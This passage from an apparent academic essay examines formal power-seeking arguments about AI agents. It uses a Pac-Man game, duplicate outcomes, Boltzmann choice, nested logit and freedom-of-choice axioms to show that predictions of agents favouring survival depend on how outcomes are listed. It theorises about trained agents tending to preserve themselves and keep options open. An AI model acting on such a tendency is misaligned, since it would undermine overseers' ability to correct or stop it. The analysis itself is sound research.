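| Each of the five final screens | 2/5 |
| Ghost, cherry and apple | 2/3 |
| "Dead" and "alive" | 1/2 |

Each of the three procedures treats everything it assigns a value to in the same way, and anyone could confirm its figure by building agents with it. "Death and survival should be interchangeable" also has more than one meaning here, as "position doesn't matter" did for the chords. In the first procedure it means swapping the value of one death screen with the value of one fruit screen, while in the third it means swapping the value of every death screen with the value of every fruit screen.

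A general rule could still say that once the list is fixed, the modeller should require invariance under every permutation of it. This is consistent, because giving equal probability to all members of an orbit satisfies every such requirement. Contradictions appear only when the rule is applied to different lists. For example, death can't have both a 1/3 probability of being best because it is one of three endings and a 3/5 probability because it covers three of five screens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for probability in general, it is trivial to respect some symmetry but contradictory to respect all of them.

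Even on a fixed list, the rule is hard to meet for anyone who knows something about the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that Carnap later limited symmetry to individuals with "the same logical nature", because the symmetry requirement is implausible for objects already known to differ in distinctive ways. Someone who knows that game designers usually reward eating fruit can still treat the cherry and the apple alike, but has no reason to treat either like death. The only symmetry left is the swap of the two fruits, which is compatible with any probability of survival. Knowledge about the designers may well support a confident forecast, but that forecast would not depend on symmetry.

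Drory proposes reversing the argument by starting with how the chords are made. Someone who knows this can work out which symmetries the process has, and Jaynes's method is then a good way to find the distribution. For goals, this means starting with how designers and training produce them. Krakovna and Kramar partly do this when they permute only the rewards of states that the agent never visited. But their swaps are symmetries of the training data, not of the learning algorithm, as the CoinRun example showed.

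### Red buses and blue buses

Economists encountered the problem of duplicates in a theory of choice. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with probability proportional to a fixed weight. The economist Gérard Debreu replied a year later with an example about recordings of Debussy and Beethoven, which textbooks usually retell with buses. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. If all three options have the same weight, the probability of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But someone who doesn't care about the colour would presumably still drive half the time.

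Boltzmann-rational agents follow Luce's rule, with weights that rise exponentially with utility. If death, the cherry and the apple have equal utilities, such an agent dies with probability 1/3. With three copies of death on the list, the probability is 3/5. More generally, let death have utility u and let T be the temperature. Then k copies of death have a combined weight of

k × e^(u/T) = e^((u + T × ln k)/T),

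so copying an option k times has the same effect as adding T × ln k to its utility. At a temperature of 1, three copies add about 1.1. This matters a great deal between equal options but little between very unequal ones. If death is worth 5, the cherry 10 and the apple 0, three copies raise the probability of death from 0.7% to 2.0%.

A maximiser with the same utilities picks the cherry however many death screens there are, so duplicate screens affect only the count of other goals the agent might have had. For a Boltzmann agent, duplicates also change the predicted behaviour of an agent whose goal is already known, so the list of outcomes has to match how the agent actually chooses. For example, a program that samples with equal weight from three death screens, a cherry and an apple dies three times in five. If it first samples with equal weight from death, cherry and apple, and picks a specific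 death screen only after drawing death, it dies one time in three.

Economists often deal with duplicates by grouping similar options into a "nest" and adding a number λ between 0 and 1 that measures how different the members are. With equal utilities, three death screens in one nest give death a probability of

3^λ / (3^λ + 2).

This equals 1/3 when λ is 0 and 3/5 when λ is 1, and death ties with survival when λ is about 0.63. Economists can estimate λ from how commuters choose, but a modeller who has never observed the agent has no such data.

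### Does the selection of goals ignore duplicates?

A commenter in an online discussion of the 2022 paper turned the problem of duplicates into a general objection. People train an agent so that the parameters they like become much more probable, rather than picking parameters evenly from an orbit. The commenter argued that any selection process people really use should be roughly unaffected by "option variegation", meaning it shouldn't favour a family of outcomes just because the family has more members. For example, a room with a few extra atoms has vastly more possible states, but nobody expects a trained agent to prefer it for that reason.

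The commenter's example is a game in which the agent decides at each step whether to stop or continue, up to a limit of T steps. Each possible reward function rewards the agent only for stopping at one particular step. If T is a million, only one of the million reward functions favours stopping at step 1, and 999,564 favour continuing beyond step 436. But a designer who wants the agent to stop at step 436 can still reward it for doing so, because the designer doesn't draw the reward function at random. Thorstad makes a similar point when adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes.

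A defender of the theorems can concede that designers may aim at one goal, but ask what happens in situations that training doesn't cover. Suppose training checks only that the agent keeps going for the first 100 steps. The 999,900 goals that favour stopping at a later step all pass this check. If training tries goals in a random order and stops at the first one that passes, about 99.97% of the resulting agents will continue beyond step 436. This process does favour a family of goals because it has more members. The commenter accepted part of this reply, calling a random draw a more reasonable model of behaviour outside training than of the overall choice of reward, though still not a very realistic one.

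The reply works only if the learner represents a million separate goals. The commenter expected the argument to fail if the number of possible reward functions doesn't grow with the number of states, as with a neural network of fixed size. If the learner could represent only "stop early", "stop midway" and "stop late", and only the first led to stopping by step 436, two-thirds of the goals would lead it to continue past that step, whether the game had a thousand steps or a million. Whether selection ignores duplicates therefore depends on the learner, and it isn't safe to assume as a general rule that it always does or never does.

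### Counting options as a measure of freedom

Retargetability theorems connect larger sets of outcomes with power because they leave more options open. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu asked how to rank menus by the freedom of choice they offer, leaving aside how good the options are. They showed that three plausible axioms, together with the assumption that the ranking is transitive, force anyone to count options:

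1. All menus with a single option offer equal freedom.
2. A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus never changes how they compare.

In Pac-Man with three death screens, the axioms imply that the death screens offer more freedom than the two fruits. By the first axiom, death screen 1 alone offers as much freedom as the cherry alone, and adding death screen 2 to both menus preserves the tie. Death screen 2 alone also ties with the apple alone, and adding the cherry to both preserves that tie. Two death screens therefore offer as much freedom as the two fruits. By the second axiom, screens 1 and 3 offer more freedom than screen 1 alone. Adding screen 2 to both menus preserves this ranking, so three death screens offer more freedom than two, and therefore more than the two fruits.

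Pattanaik and Xu themselves illustrated the difficulty with transport. Under the first axiom, a menu with only a train and a menu with only a blue car offer equal choice. Under the third, adding a red car to both menus should keep them equal, yet a train and a red car seem to offer more choice than two cars of different colours. The third axiom is the most plausible source of the problem, because how much an option adds to a menu depends on what is already there.

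Pattanaik and Xu later ranked menus by the smallest number of groups their options can be sorted into so that all options in a group are similar to each other. Three similar death screens then count as one option. This number is enough to measure freedom even when an option could belong to either of two groups, like the middle one of the endings worth 10, 9.9 and 9.8. But permuting utilities requires a definite list of outcomes, which the number of groups doesn't provide.

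### Four rules for the same game

Suppose that Pac-Man can choose which of three ghosts kills him, that the three death screens look different, and that no plausible goal depends on which ghost it was. Four rules for listing the outcomes then give these verdicts:

| Count as separate outcomes | Death : survival | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| All physically different results | 3:2, if each ending covers equally many physical states | depends on irrelevant physics |
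| Results that the agent can tell apart | 3:2 | noticing isn't caring |
| Results that some plausible goal values differently | 1:2 | requires knowledge of the goals |
| Results that aren't near-duplicates | 1:2, or 1:1 if the fruits are near-duplicates too | requires a measure of similarity |

Gallow's argument for grand worlds also supports using the finest physical description, because it excludes no preference in advance. But the agent can't control individual atoms, so each ending becomes a lottery over a huge number of physical states. If the five lotteries have the same form, relabelling can exchange them and death wins by three to two. If a fruit screen covers twice as many physical states as a death screen, relabelling can't exchange them, and the guarantee disappears because of a difference unrelated to fruit or death.

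One advantage of counting outcomes as different only when the agent can tell them apart is that an engineer can check this. Also, an agent can't respond to a difference it can't detect. However, better detection can reverse the conclusion about which outcome is favoured, even if what the agent wants stays the same. If the ghosts differ only in colour and the agent sees the game in black and white, the three death screens count as one outcome and survival gets two-thirds of the orbit. If the agent sees the game in colour, they count as three outcomes and survival gets only two-fifths.

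A rule based on goals avoids this mistake, since a difference can't affect what the agent chooses if it is irrelevant to every plausible goal. But a single unusual goal can change which outcomes the rule lists. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent cares which ghost kills it. The rule now requires five outcomes, and survival's share drops from 2/3 to 2/5. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.99 × 2/3 + 0.01 × 2/5 = 0.664, which is far more sensible. But someone who can supply those weights already knows a good deal about the agent's goals and is no longer relying on a rule for listing outcomes.

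Merging near-duplicates seems the most natural answer to the red and blue buses, and Thorstad's imagined defender does the same with Dreamland. Merging can be accurate even when the duplicates aren't exact. Suppose the values of death and the two fruits are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best death screen is worth at most ε more than the merged outcome. Merging then gives the wrong choice only if the better fruit's value exceeds the merged outcome's by less than ε. This has probability ε − ε³/3, so when ε is 0.01, the chance of a wrong choice is less than 1%.

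This calculation measures similarity by the agent's values. Two screens that look almost identical to a person could differ greatly in value to an agent trained to avoid the red ghost. So the rule is reliable when it approximates the one based on goals, and using it also requires knowing something about those goals.

Tarsney's argument requires invariance under all permutations of a given list of outcomes, but it doesn't determine what counts as one outcome. Tarsney comes closest to addressing this with a remark that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is arguably impossible if outcomes are fine-grained enough.

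In Tarsney's result about survival, one choice offers every lottery that the other does and some more. This result doesn't depend on symmetry. The proof requires only that every range of utility functions has some probability. Merging outcomes can't reverse the result, because any lottery that was available after both choices is still available after both. However, merging can remove the advantage if the extra lotteries differ only in ways that the merged list ignores.

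When neither of two choices includes the other, Tarsney proves that even full symmetry on an agreed list of outcomes can fail to settle how they compare. For example, suppose there are three outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leave the other two equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others.

| Goal | Rule one outcome out | Favour one outcome | Better choice |
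|---|---|---|---|
| One bad outcome: 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 | rule one out |
| One good outcome: 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 | favour one |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. Both preferences hold however the values are permuted. Tarsney concludes that any notion of power derived from first principles, without facts about how a class of agents gets its goals, will either leave some pairs of situations unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.
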